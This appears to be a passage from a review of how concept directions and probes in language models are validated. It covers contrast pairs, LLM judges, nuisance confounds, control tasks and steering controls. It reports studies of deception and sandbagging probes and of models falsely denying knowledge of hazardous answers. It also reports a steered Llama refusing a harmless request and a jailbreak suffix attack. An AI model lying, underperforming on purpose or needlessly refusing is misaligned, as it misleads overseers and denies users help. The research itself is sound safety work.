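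Fichtel, Prange and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Attribute-Based Activation Steering of LLMs for Group-Specific Explanation Generation*, had the same worry about their own method. They wanted to steer models to give explanations suited to a particular group, such as game developers or philosophers. They used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to list attributes of the writers' style and knowledge from 500 answers in each of 11 question-and-answer forums. The most characteristic attributes became pairs such as "You include code snippets" and "You do NOT include code snippets". The steering vector for each group was a weighted sum of the activation differences.

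The same Qwen model also wrote some of the explanations, so its good results might have depended on choosing the attributes itself. Fichtel and colleagues therefore had a Llama and a Ministral model extract the attributes instead. They compared the new steering vectors with the originals by cosine similarity, averaged over the 11 groups and the steered layers.

| Steered model | Attributes from Llama | Attributes from Ministral |
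|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.96 | 0.93 |

They conclude that the method is robust to the choice of model, though they did not generate explanations with the new vectors. Part of the similarity may come from how they built the pairs. In their example, the negative sentence contains the words "do NOT", whichever model extracted the attribute. If all the pairs have this form, the effect of negation adds up across them, and two vectors could look alike even if their attributes had little in common. Comparing the vectors for two different groups, such as pilots and chemists, would show how large this effect is.

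The choice of who writes the pairs can also affect the layer at which a concept appears. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, studied where in a model each of seven concepts becomes separable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had written all the pairs, and Henry warns that the results may describe Claude's idea of each concept, projected onto other models. He repeated the analysis in four models with pairs from 14 language models. The kinds of concept stayed in broadly the same order, but the depth at which individual concepts were most separable typically shifted by about 9.4% of the model's depth, or about three layers in a 32-layer model. A layer chosen with one author's pairs may therefore not be the best layer for another's.

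### Language models as judges

Scherbakov and colleagues also tested their directions on 128,000 conversations between users and chatbots and 128,000 web passages, none of them generated for the study. For each side of each concept pair, they picked the 128 texts with the strongest activity along the direction and marked where the activity peaked. Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, then judged whether the marked words expressed the concept.

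The judge accepted 49–54% of the candidates, and every concept pair had at least one accepted example in every model. Contrasts of style, such as formal and casual language, had the most examples, while specialised contrasts, such as safe memory access versus memory errors in code, had the fewest.

These criteria are fairly lenient. A text had up to five marked places and needed only one clear match. The judge was also given the definition and the side each mark was supposed to express, which may have made it more likely to agree. The candidates were the top 0.1% of the texts, so the acceptance rate doesn't show how a direction scores ordinary text.

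For the steering test, gpt-oss-120b wrote neutral prompts on the theme of each concept pair, and the researchers kept 24 for each of 1,035 pairs. The same model then gave every steered reply a single score from 0 to 2 that combined concept, relevance and fluency, much as in the AxBench test described earlier. At the best setting for each steered model, the average score was between 1.18 and 1.27.

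At the highest steering strength, 47% of Qwen's replies were highly repetitive when the model was steered toward the second concept of a pair, and 17% when it was steered toward the first. For Gemma, the figures were 2% and 1%. One example suggests that a direction can do something other than its name implies. When a user asked for help understanding a new office policy, Llama, steered toward terseness, gave only a short refusal, "I can't help with that."

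Language models helped write the definitions, wrote the stories and the steering prompts, and judged both tests. The models came from different developers, so the judge wasn't grading its own output. But if language models make the same mistake about a concept, that mistake could end up in the definition and the stories, and the judge might miss it.

A jailbreak test depends less on the definitions, because it measures harmful output rather than the judge's view of a concept. Scherbakov and colleagues used an attack that appends an optimised, seemingly meaningless string to a harmful request. They identified the safety-related directions that this string shifted most and steered against them. In Qwen3-8B, this lowered the average score for harmful compliance from 0.53 to 0.08, while random directions of the same strength lowered it to 0.38. In Llama, the score fell from 0.34 to 0.20, compared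 with 0.33 for random directions. Refusals of harmless requests did not increase. The directions can therefore be useful even if their names are only approximately right.

### What human raters found

Henry later had people check the pairs from 14 language models, a pool he had extended to cover 17 concepts. The 31 raters provided 540 usable ratings. For 14 of the concepts, the validation rate was at least 76%. But only 66% of the individual pairs that people rated were clean on this first pass, and none of the ten pairs rated for moral valence were. If those ten were a random sample, up to about a quarter of the moral valence pairs could still be clean.

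The negative texts were meant to be morally neutral, but the language models wrote opposites, so the pairs contrasted good with bad. Henry concludes that the direction tracks whether a text is morally good or bad, not whether it has moral content. He found the same fault, less severely, in a few other concepts.

Classification accuracy on held-out pairs can't reveal this mistake, because the same people wrote those pairs and repeated the mistake in them. Suppose a text scores 2 along the direction if it describes a good act, −2 if it describes a bad one, and 0 if it has no moral content. The AUROC on the held-out pairs is 1, since they also set good against bad. But if half of the moral texts describe good acts and half describe bad ones, half of them score above a neutral text and half below it, so the direction is no better than guessing at detecting moral content.

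A causal test can miss the mistake too. Henry's companion paper, *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), removed each concept's direction from the activations and measured how much closer together the two sides were at the last layer. The test covered the same 17 concepts, including moral valence, in 29 models. In 21 of the 493 concept-model combinations, mostly in GPT-2 models, removing the direction did not bring the sides closer, and the paper left these out. In each of the other 472, removing the concept's direction had a larger effect than removing any of ten random directions. On average, it reduced the separation by 66%, compared with 0.07% for a random direction. This shows that the direction matters for telling the two sides apart, even though they were the wrong two sides to compare.

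Pairs of opposites can be a valid choice. Scherbakov and colleagues chose them deliberately and named each direction after both sides. They criticise contrasting one emotion with the average of many others. Most of the others are negative, so a direction for calm found this way mainly represents pleasant versus unpleasant feeling, and it changes whenever the list of emotions does. The pairs Henry used might have been acceptable if he had called his direction "good versus bad".

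People can also check the pairs before anyone computes a direction. For *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026), human annotators rated pairs of short phrases, and the researchers kept only those that met criteria set beforehand. The annotators saw the pairs in random order with the sides shuffled, knew only that they were judging short phrases, and got no help from language models. Every rejected pair failed the criterion for the kind of standard it was meant to involve, such as moral or prudential (concerning a person's own interests). The researchers confirmed only eight of the ten prudential pairs they needed in the first round, so they had 17 spare ones rated and confirmed seven more.

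Each annotator rated up to 225 pairs in about two hours, or roughly one every 32 seconds. At that speed, one person would need about 92 hours to check ten pairs for each of the 1,036 concepts in the story dataset. Stories of 200 to 400 words would take several times as long to check, but a small team could still do it.

### Defining the concept and filtering the pairs

Defining a concept precisely before anyone writes a text can prevent some mistakes. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) call this step delineation in *What are They Thinking?* They defined four concepts (ambition, investigation, democracy and envy), each by a list of features. Human annotators and language models then used the same definitions to decide whether a text contained the concept.

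One set of pairs used sentences from old books as templates, to give both sides of a pair the same structure. One template was "I want the girls to understand this," said Miss Anstice with decision. GPT-4o imitated it twice to make a pair for ambition. In the positive version, Jake confidently announces that he aims to reach a million followers this year. In the negative version, Sarah posts with certainty that she needs the followers to see something. The book sentence has nothing to do with ambition, so its structure can't favour either side. But the two versions still differ in the speaker's name and gender, and in whether they include a number. Such differences average out over many pairs only if GPT-4o doesn't associate them with ambition.

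To check that GPT-4o had followed its instructions, Abdelwahab and colleagues had it label all the examples again without relying on the intended label, and kept only the pairs whose two sides received opposite labels. They refined the labelling prompt until it was more than 90% accurate on at least 360 human-labelled examples. The final sets contain 8,296 to 15,350 examples per concept. This procedure would probably have caught Henry's problem, as long as the definition made clear that a bad act also has moral content. Otherwise, the human labels could have contained the same mistake.

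*AutoLexSteer* automates even more of the work. As described earlier, its pairs are lists of clues for two neighbouring words, such as "bank" and "treasury". A lexical database suggests neighbours for each of 15 target words, and GPT-4o selects the suitable ones and writes 500 pairs of lists for each combination. Four filters then remove about three-quarters of these:

- a set of fixed rules rejects lists that contain the answer or a near-synonym, use vague words such as "thing", or differ in length by more than two tokens
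- GPT-4o checks, among other things, that the shared clues fit both words
- a linear classifier tests whether the studied model's activations distinguish the two sides
- a final comparison removes near-duplicates

The first two filters check for specific mistakes in the text. The classifier shows only that the two sides differ, and Henry's pairs for moral valence would pass it easily.

GPT-4o also wrote the sentences for testing the steering vectors and judged the results. On sentences that would normally lead to the neighbouring word, steering toward the target scored an average of 0.66 out of 2. On unrelated sentences it scored 0.18, so the vectors were fairly specific, though their effect on the intended sentences was moderate. It scored 1.28 on sentences that already called for the target word, but the model would often have produced that word without steering. People rated 200 of the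 judged items and agreed with GPT-4o on 87%, which supports the scores but doesn't show that the clue lists were good.

The automation relies on the database to supply neighbouring words. For behaviours such as refusal and sycophancy, the researchers had to choose the contrasting words by hand, so a person still decided what counted as the negative side.

### Which comparisons are missing?

The swaps above replace the language model that wrote the pairs with another model, or with several. They don't show how close a direction from model-written pairs would be to one from pairs that people wrote for the same definition.

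Fichtel and colleagues come closest to testing this with one of their baselines. It averages the activations on 500 forum answers by members of a group and subtracts the average for the other groups, so the contrast comes directly from human writing, including its peculiarities. When they used this vector to steer Qwen toward game developers and asked how DNA works, the model responded with program code that explained very little. With their own vector, built from the short attribute sentences, the model compared DNA to the code of a game.

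With the same prompt, the vector from human answers scored higher than the vector from attribute sentences for suiting the group (0.69 against 0.39) and lower for factual accuracy (0.13 against 0.26). The classifier that scored how well the text suited the group was trained on answers from the same forums, so it may have given high scores to text that merely resembled forum posts. Nine biologists, philosophers and game developers rated the explanations' fit to the group at 4.2 out of 5 for the vector from attribute sentences and 3.5 for the vector from human answers, but in that comparison the attributes also appeared in the prompt. The two vectors also come from different forms of text, one from whole answers and the other from single sentences, so comparing them gives little evidence about whether human or machine authorship itself matters.

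The story experiments also don't show whether a model's own replies yield better directions than another model's text, because other models wrote all of the stories. The steering results do show that text from another model can yield a direction that changes what the studied model writes.

Both generators also worked from the same definition of the concept, so the figure of 0.87 doesn't measure how much the direction depends on who defines it. Two researchers might define deception differently, one counting only false statements and the other also counting true statements meant to mislead. If the same language model wrote stories from both definitions, the cosine similarity between the two resulting directions would measure how much the definition matters.

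## What does accurate detection in new text prove?

A high AUROC on new text shows that a probe usually ranks texts with the concept above texts without it, but the probe may also measure something else. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) demonstrates this with two hypothetical scores. Let T be 1 for a text that expresses the concept and 0 for one that doesn't, and let N be 1 for a text that has some nuisance feature and 0 for one that doesn't. The first score is T, and the second is T + αN, where α is between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5, texts with the concept get 1 or 1.5 on the second score, and texts without it get 0 or 0.5. Both scores therefore rank every text with the concept above every text without it and have an AUROC of 1, but the second score also changes when only the nuisance changes.

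Psychologists have studied this problem since the 1950s. They call it construct validity, which is whether the evidence supports treating a score as a measure of the named concept and not of something else. An AUROC mostly provides convergent evidence, which shows that the score changes when the concept does. It provides less discriminant evidence, which shows that the score stays the same when a related attribute changes and the concept doesn't.

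When the scores are noisy, the contaminated score can even look better than the clean one. Suppose both scores also contain Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the nuisance is present in 90% of the positive texts and 10% of the negative ones. The clean score then has an AUROC of 0.92 and the contaminated score 0.97, because the nuisance helps predict the concept. On positive texts without the nuisance and negative texts with it, the clean score's AUROC is still 0.92, but the contaminated score's falls to 0.76. A researcher who picks the probe with the highest overall AUROC would pick the contaminated one.

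### Edits that change only the nuisance

Klein measured how strongly real probes respond to a nuisance, using Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B in four settings. In the first, the concept was a restaurant reviewer's opinion of the service, and the nuisance was their opinion of the food. Human writers had edited the reviews so that only the opinion of the food changed. In the second, probes distinguished surgeons' biographies from nurses' biographies. The nuisance was the person's gender, which a language model changed by swapping pronouns, gendered nouns and first names.

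The other two settings used product reviews, with negative sentiment as the concept. The edits added or removed either a negation (e.g. changing "doesn't work" to "fails") or a reference to the writer (e.g. changing "Would recommend" to "I would recommend"). Two language models checked all the edits, and Klein kept only those that both accepted.

He trained the probes on texts in which the nuisance matched the concept 90% of the time. For each setting and model, he compared 70 probes, including mean differences and logistic regressions from seven layers. To measure the nuisance's effect, he divided the average change in score after an edit by the average gap in score between texts with and without the concept. An effect of 1 means that changing the nuisance moves the score as far as changing the concept. The table shows the range of effects among probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent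 to the best probe's, within a margin of 0.01.

| Concept | Nuisance | Effect of the nuisance, Qwen | Effect of the nuisance, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative sentiment | Negation | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |
| Negative sentiment | First person | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |

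For the biographies, 65 of the 70 Qwen probes were as accurate as the best one, yet some responded to gender more than four times as strongly as others. The rank correlation between accuracy and sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 across settings, so accuracy wasn't even a rough guide to sensitivity. Convergent evidence didn't distinguish the probes either, because all the most accurate restaurant probes responded fully to edits that changed the opinion of the service, whether or not they also responded to the opinion of the food.

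Most of the effect came from the training data. When Klein made the nuisance independent of the concept, the average effect in the most accurate probes stayed within ±0.08 in every setting except the restaurant reviews, where it ranged from 0.02 to 0.28 for Qwen. Writers of ordinary product reviews refer to themselves about equally often whether or not they are satisfied, but the probes still learned to use the first person as a cue for sentiment when the training set linked the two.

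The restaurant reviews are harder because the model's own directions for the two opinions are similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.65–0.83. Even after training on balanced data, changing the opinion of the food typically moved an individual Qwen score by 0.25, but the score went up for some reviews and down for others, so the shifts mostly cancelled in the average.

Two other language models read a sample of the accepted negation edits and judged that 12–22% had changed the opinion, its strength or a fact, or had broken the text. The edits change the model's input rather than its activations, so they show what a score responds to but not whether the model uses that information.

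### How to choose among accurate probes

Researchers can't always balance the training data, and writing edits takes work. Klein recommends a rule for choosing a probe that needs only labels for the nuisance in a development set. Researchers choose the probe with the highest AUROC on texts where the concept and the nuisance disagree, rather than the highest overall AUROC. He also recommends adding nuisance-erased probes to the candidates. To train one, researchers estimate how the nuisance shifts activations among texts of the same class, project out that shift, and fit a classifier.

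The table shows how strongly the chosen Qwen probe responded to the nuisance under each rule.

| Concept and nuisance | Highest overall AUROC | Highest AUROC where they disagree | Same rule, with nuisance-erased probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service and food | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Occupation and gender | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Sentiment and negation | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Sentiment and first person | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

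In both models, the rule lowered the average overall AUROC only slightly, by at most 0.012, or 0.007 when nuisance-erased probes were available. However, the chosen restaurant probe still responded to the food. A high AUROC on the disagreeing texts doesn't by itself prove that a probe is valid, because a probe that only detects the absence of the nuisance would also rank those texts perfectly.

### Control tasks

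A different kind of check measures how well a probe does when there is nothing meaningful to find. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to read parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kinds of probe to predict it. A probe can learn this control task only by memorising which tag belongs to which word. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

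A linear probe on ELMo's first layer was 97.2% accurate on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The network's high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo because the network could have memorised much of the task. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second, but their selectivity was higher on the second, at 31.4 points against 26.0.

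*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure (2020)* objects that the control task is unlike real language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's tag.

Memorisation isn't a risk for a mean difference computed from separate contrast pairs, because the procedure never uses the test examples. But the two classes in the test set may differ so much that many unrelated directions separate them. Noël therefore adapted the control task by scrambling the pairs instead of the test labels. If d₁, …, d_N are the differences between the two sides of the pairs, then

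content-free direction = (s₁d₁ + … + s_N d_N)/N,

where each s is +1 or −1 at random. About half of the differences now point backwards, so whatever they have in common mostly cancels. The pairs, the model and the scoring remain the same.

Noël applied this control to the 204 pairs from one of the evaluation-awareness studies he reanalysed. He tested four Qwen2.5 models, each with two prompt formats because the study's code contains both and doesn't show which one produced the published scores. On average, content-free directions reached 70–116% of the published score, depending on the model and format, and exceeded it in two of the eight combinations. The published score was at least two standard deviations above the control for one model with the first format and for two other models with the second.

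Meaningless directions do so well partly because the scoring takes the best layer and ignores the direction's sign. The test questions are also easy to tell from real user requests by their wording. A classifier using only word counts separated the two with an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.595 for length alone. Words such as "choice" and "would" indicated a test question, while "write" and "message" indicated a real request.

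The word-count classifier learned from labelled examples in the test set and the probe didn't, so the comparison doesn't show that word counts detect evaluation awareness better than the probe does. But any direction related to the prompts' format or source could score well on this set, so a high score is weak evidence of awareness of being tested.

The problem affects refusal as well as evaluation awareness. Word counts reached an AUROC of 0.993 on the harmful and harmless requests that Arditi and colleagues used to study refusal. Noël tested 11 combinations of a model and one of the two concepts, and the real direction scored at least two standard deviations above the control in only three. But the AUROCs for refusal were already close to 1, which left little room to exceed the control, so a direction that fails this test may still represent the concept.

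### Surface cues in truthfulness benchmarks

Researchers often test truth probes on benchmarks that pair correct answers with incorrect ones. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) used a classifier to separate the two by six simple features of the answer, such as its length and the number of negations and hedging words. Without seeing the question, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.715 on TruthfulQA, 0.821 on the medical benchmark MedHallu and 0.973 on HaluEval QA, where the false answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3.

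On TruthfulQA, negation was the most useful cue. The questions concern common misconceptions, so the correct answer is often a denial. The cues can't fully explain probes' performance on this benchmark, since Sadeghi and Becker's best truthfulness probes had AUROCs of 0.96–0.98. But a probe trained on these answers can learn to rely on the cues.

To test for this, Namjoo and colleagues had a language model write 131 new pairs with the cues reversed, so that the false answer was longer, hedged and began with a negation. They used TruthfulQA to train classifiers on the activations or embeddings of nine models. On the reversed pairs, five of the nine classifiers picked the true answer less than half the time. The classifier for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was right on 26.7% of them, compared with 63.4% on new pairs written without regard to the cues.

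Namjoo and colleagues then removed the TruthfulQA pairs that most reinforced the cues, leaving 476 of 790 and lowering the AUROC of the six features to 0.528. Training on this subset raised the Llama classifier's accuracy on the reversed pairs to 45.0%, still below chance. Other differences between true and false answers probably remain in the subset.

A word-based baseline can explain more of the detection accuracy for some concepts than for others. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes (2026)* reports AUROCs of 0.90–0.98 for detecting toxic text and jailbreaks from weighted word counts, without activations. Sentiment was harder to detect this way because the meaning of phrases such as "not bad" depends on how the words combine.

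Activations can also contain more than the surface cues. *Structured but Silent (2026)* trained probes to predict which capabilities a user's request calls for, then tested them on 220 requests with misleading wording. Probes on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model were 60% accurate, compared with 39% for predictions based on word counts. The probes were 94% accurate on ordinary requests, so the misleading wording caused errors in their predictions too, though fewer than in those based on word counts.

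### Transfer to other datasets

A probe that relies on the peculiarities of one dataset should do worse on another, unless the two datasets share those peculiarities. *Rift (2026)* reports that a probe trained on lies about one kind of fact detected lies about other kinds perfectly. However, every lie came from a prompt that proposed a fiction game, and every honest answer came from a short, direct question, so the probe may have learned to recognise the game. Testing the probe on other kinds of fact can't rule this out, because the prompts for lies and honest answers still differ in the same way.

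Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, also tested a probe in situations that differed from its training data. They trained it on role-play scenarios. Its AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two datasets about insider trading, and 0.606 on one about sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability.

Probes trained directly on the new datasets reached AUROCs of 0.87–0.95, so the activations did contain the information needed to detect deception. When Yoo and Skapars restricted the original probe to 8 to 15 principal components of its training data, its AUROC rose by more than 0.2 on the two harder datasets. Choosing those components required labelled examples from the harder datasets, which limits the method's practical use. But the improvement suggests that the original probe failed because it relied on features specific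 to the role-play data, not because the model represents each kind of deception in an unrelated way.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Probes trained on one of five kinds of truth, such as logical or fictional truth, worked well on the other four. They almost completely failed (AUROC of about 0.55) to detect sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. A single probe trained on all the kinds of data did well on each of them. A general direction may therefore exist even when probes transfer poorly, but the joint probe's success doesn't show how well it would detect a kind of lie missing from its training data.

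Several specialised deception probes may work better than one general probe. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that a universal probe improved the AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. They chose the probes after seeing the results, so 0.108 is an upper limit. The instruction pair used to build a probe accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance.

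In *RepBench*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested transfer for many more concepts. They collected texts for 94 targets, such as causal reasoning and deception, each from at least two independent benchmarks. They computed directions from all but one of a target's benchmarks and tested them on the one left out. Over 12 models, the mean difference had an average AUROC of 0.814, but scores for individual targets ranged from 0.51 for discovering abstract rules to 1.00 for faithful summarisation, with 0.68 for deception.

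Some of this transfer may come from vocabulary. In another test, Li and colleagues took each target's average activations over half of its benchmarks and tried to match them to the same target's average over the other half. They found the right target among all 94 in 12.0% of cases with activations and in 10.1% with weighted word counts. The rate for randomly grouped texts was 1.0%. In a comparison of 16 targets, using three benchmarks on each side instead of one raised the success rate from 20.6% to 33.9%.

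A more demanding test reverses a correlation that probes may have relied on. Von Klinski and colleagues suspected that truth probes had learned to detect whether an answer follows instructions. In one of their tests, the model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The true answer, 13, appeared in round brackets, and the false answer, 11, in square ones. All but one of the probes from earlier work had an AUROC below 0.4, so they tended to rank the false answer that followed the instruction above the true answer that didn't. The remaining probe often ranked false answers above true ones in other tests.

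To train a new probe, von Klinski and colleagues added questions with an instruction to answer falsely, so that only the false answers followed the instruction. This probe scored 1.00 on the test with the brackets. But removing known confounders can leave others in place. In Gemma 4, an earlier probe scored almost perfectly on all three of their tests with reversed correlations, but had an AUROC of 0.171 when true and false answers appeared under the same persona.

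### What can each kind of test rule out?

The tests below run from weakest to strongest as evidence that a probe measures the concept. The order is approximate, because the difficulty of a test on new data depends on how those data differ from the training data.

| Test | What success makes unlikely | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs | The probe relies on accidents of individual pairs | Anything that all the pairs share |
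| New framings | It relies on one particular wording | Cues common to all the framings |
| New datasets | It relies on the peculiarities of one source | A nuisance that accompanies the concept in both sources |
| Natural text | It works only on text written for research | A nuisance that accompanies the concept in real life |
| Nuisance-only edits | It relies on the nuisance that was edited | Any other nuisance |

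Testing a probe on natural text shows how it performs on the kind of text it will be used on, including text unrelated to the concept. It can also show that a direction responds in unexpected places. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, computed vectors for 171 emotions from stories and applied them to ordinary documents. Even when a document contained the name of the emotion, the vector was most active on that word in only 6.1% of cases, and at least 52% of the vectors peaked on tokens with no conceptual content. Such tokens may still carry information about the words before them, which is a reason not to judge a direction by its most active tokens alone.

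A probe can do well on natural text by relying on a feature that is only correlated with the concept. In the biographies that Klein used, 85% of the surgeons were men and 91% of the nurses were women. A probe for occupation that partly relies on gender would therefore do well on randomly chosen biographies. Changing the gender while keeping the occupation would reveal that reliance.

Sometimes researchers can find examples that already hold the nuisance constant. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) studied a benchmark in which models falsely deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, checking only whether a reply denied knowledge distinguished lies from honest replies with an AUROC of 0.916. They therefore compared 78 lies and 112 honest replies that all read "I do not know the answer." On these replies, their main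 directions, computed from deceptive and honest role-play, did no better than random directions could in Llama and Qwen, and only reached the edge of the random range in Gemma. In Mistral, one of the main directions exceeded that range.

Al Zami and colleagues got better results with a direction built for this case. They contrasted questions the model can answer with questions nobody can answer, and put the same scripted denial after each one. The direction separated lies from identically worded honest replies clearly in two of the four models and narrowly in a third. But the lies and honest replies answered different questions, so the direction might partly reflect what the questions were about.

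## What does successful steering prove?

Steering seems to provide the causal evidence that detection tests lack, because researchers change the activations and observe how the model's behavior changes. The usual argument is that if adding a direction makes a model behave as the concept's name suggests, and adding other directions of the same size doesn't, then the model's later layers must respond to this direction in particular. On this argument, the model itself must use the direction to represent the concept.

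Good experiments can show that adding a vector changes a model's behaviour, but it doesn't follow that the model ordinarily uses that direction to represent the concept. Later layers may respond to only part of the vector, or to a change in activations that never occurs in ordinary use. The behaviour may also change for some other reason. Gao and colleagues' vectors steered judgements strongly, but their average effect fell to zero when the researchers reversed the answer letters.

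### Do models treat these directions differently from random ones?

In preliminary experiments on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 1.7B, researchers rotated the activation at a prompt's last token in an early layer and measured how far the activation near the end of the model moved. Small rotations toward a random direction barely moved it, as if the layers in between had corrected them. Rotations toward a mean difference had an effect at much smaller angles for the contrasts between English and Mandarin, Python and Haskell, and male and female. The random directions were differences between activations on unrelated web texts, which makes them a stronger comparison than arbitrary vectors. In Qwen3, a rotation of about 20 degrees toward Mandarin turned about 80% of the output tokens into Mandarin.

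Languages differ more sharply than most concepts. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) tested steering on seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and corrigibility, in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Raj chose each layer and strength using one set of questions, then tested the same settings on new questions. Across 109 settings, steering moved the probability of the target answer in the intended direction by an average of 12.4 percentage points on the new questions, compared with 12.5 on the first set. Three kinds of control had average effects close to zero: random vectors of the same length, directions computed from pairs with scrambled labels, and random vectors scaled to disturb the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector did.

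*From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) tested both adding and subtracting a vector for explaining things by analogy in Gemma 2 9B. Adding the vector raised a score for analogies from 2.74 to 3.53. On prompts that naturally call for analogies, subtracting it lowered the score from 3.22 to 2.41.

### What control directions can rule out

The spread of random controls' individual effects is more informative than their average. A random vector and its opposite are equally likely to be drawn and tend to have opposite effects, so the average will be near zero even if each vector has a large effect. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), the one random direction used as a control lowered the measured outcome by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at another. The real direction moved it much further, by 18–34 points relative to the random one.

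In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) compared 960 controls with one mean-difference direction intended to make Qwen3 14B less sycophantic. They scaled all the vectors to cause the same average Kullback–Leibler divergence on neutral prompts. At that scale, the mean-difference direction changed the log-odds between two answers by 4.23.

| Control | Standard deviation of its cosine with the real direction | Effect that 5% of controls exceeded | Controls that beat the real direction |
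|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | 0.01 | 2.35 | 0 of 320 |
| Random vectors within the eight leading principal components | 0.34 | 3.84 | 0 of 320 |
| Directions from pairs with scrambled labels | 0.58 | 4.12 | 4 of 320 |

Even among random vectors, which are almost perpendicular to the real direction, one in twenty had more than half of its effect.

Scrambling the labels looks like the strictest control, but it has a flaw. Most of what the differences share cancels, and the researchers then scale up the remainder, which can still point along the real direction or against it. The spread of its cosine with the real direction is roughly

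A = √(average of (dᵢ·u)²) / √(average of ‖dᵢ‖²),

where dᵢ is the difference for pair i and u is the mean difference scaled to length 1. If all the differences were parallel, A would be 1, and every scrambled direction would lie exactly along the real one or exactly opposite to it. With the noise ratio r from the formula for sample size, A is about 1/√(1 + r). Pairs that agree well therefore make poor scrambled controls, and adding pairs doesn't help. The four scrambled directions that beat the real one had cosines of 0.80–0.93 with it, so they were close to being the same direction. The same leakage could have raised the scores of the content-free directions in Noël's detection test, which ignored a direction's sign.

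A better control is a direction computed the same way from examples that lack the concept. *PRISM* (2026) examined a direction meant to capture a hidden motive for complying with requests. It compared this with a control direction computed from the same two kinds of prompt, but only from refusals, where that motive can't be at work. In Llama 3.1 8B, the control changed compliance at least as much as the original direction did. Both directions probably captured which prompt the model had received, a problem that comparison with a random vector would not have revealed.

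### Inputs that move the wrong way

In 2024, Tan and colleagues showed that the average effect of steering can differ greatly from its effect on individual questions. They steered a Llama 2 and a Qwen1.5 chat model at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. For each question, they subtracted the other answer's score from the intended answer's score and fitted a line to this difference against steering strength. A question is anti-steerable if its line has a negative slope, which means that steering moves the model away from the intended behaviour. In several of their 40 datasets, almost half of the questions were anti-steerable.

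Part of the variation depended on which answer was the intended one. Suppose the slope is 3 when the intended answer is "Yes" and −1 when it is "No". The average of 1 looks like a modest success, but steering moves the model away from the intended answer on half of the questions. Tan and colleagues had already balanced the letters and words in their pairs, so balancing can't remove this bias. The favoured answer also differed between datasets, and in many of them most of the variation remained unexplained.

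Tan and colleagues also applied the vectors to prompts with an added instruction that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that worked on the original prompts usually still worked, but less well on average, especially in Qwen. They transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is inconvenient, because people usually steer a model to get behaviour it doesn't already show.

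Newer models also have anti-steerable inputs. Steering had a large average effect in Qwen3 14B, but it shifted at least seven of the 128 questions that Luo and colleagues used in the wrong direction by 1.5 or more.

Multiple-choice results may also not hold for written answers. Raj applied the frozen settings to open-ended prompts and had a language model rate the target behaviour from 0 to 4.

| Behaviour | Steered away from it | Unsteered | Steered toward it |
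|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy moved as intended in both directions. Steering toward hallucination and steering away from it both increased it by the same amount, which suggests that the vector mainly disturbed the model. The test used only 24 prompts per behaviour in each model.

### Steering compared with prompting

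*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found that adding a concept's direction steered models much less well than asking for the concept in a prompt. One might expect the two to work about equally well if the direction were the model's own representation of the concept. The paper tested 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in two Gemma 2 models. On the benchmark's scale from 0 to 2, prompting scored 0.894, a common form of fine-tuning called LoRA scored 0.615, and adding the mean difference scored 0.239. The same mean differences detected the concepts with an average AUROC of 0.942, the highest of any method. Linear probes detected them almost as well but steered even worse, at 0.098. This fits the gap between the best direction for reading a concept and the best one for steering.

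The scoring gives 0 to a response that expresses the concept perfectly but ignores the user's instruction, and stronger steering always made the models follow instructions less well. The training texts may also have lowered the mean difference's score. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive texts and the Gemma model to be steered wrote the negative ones, so the mean difference includes any differences between the two models' writing. That can't be the whole explanation, because a trained direction based on the same texts scored 0.543.

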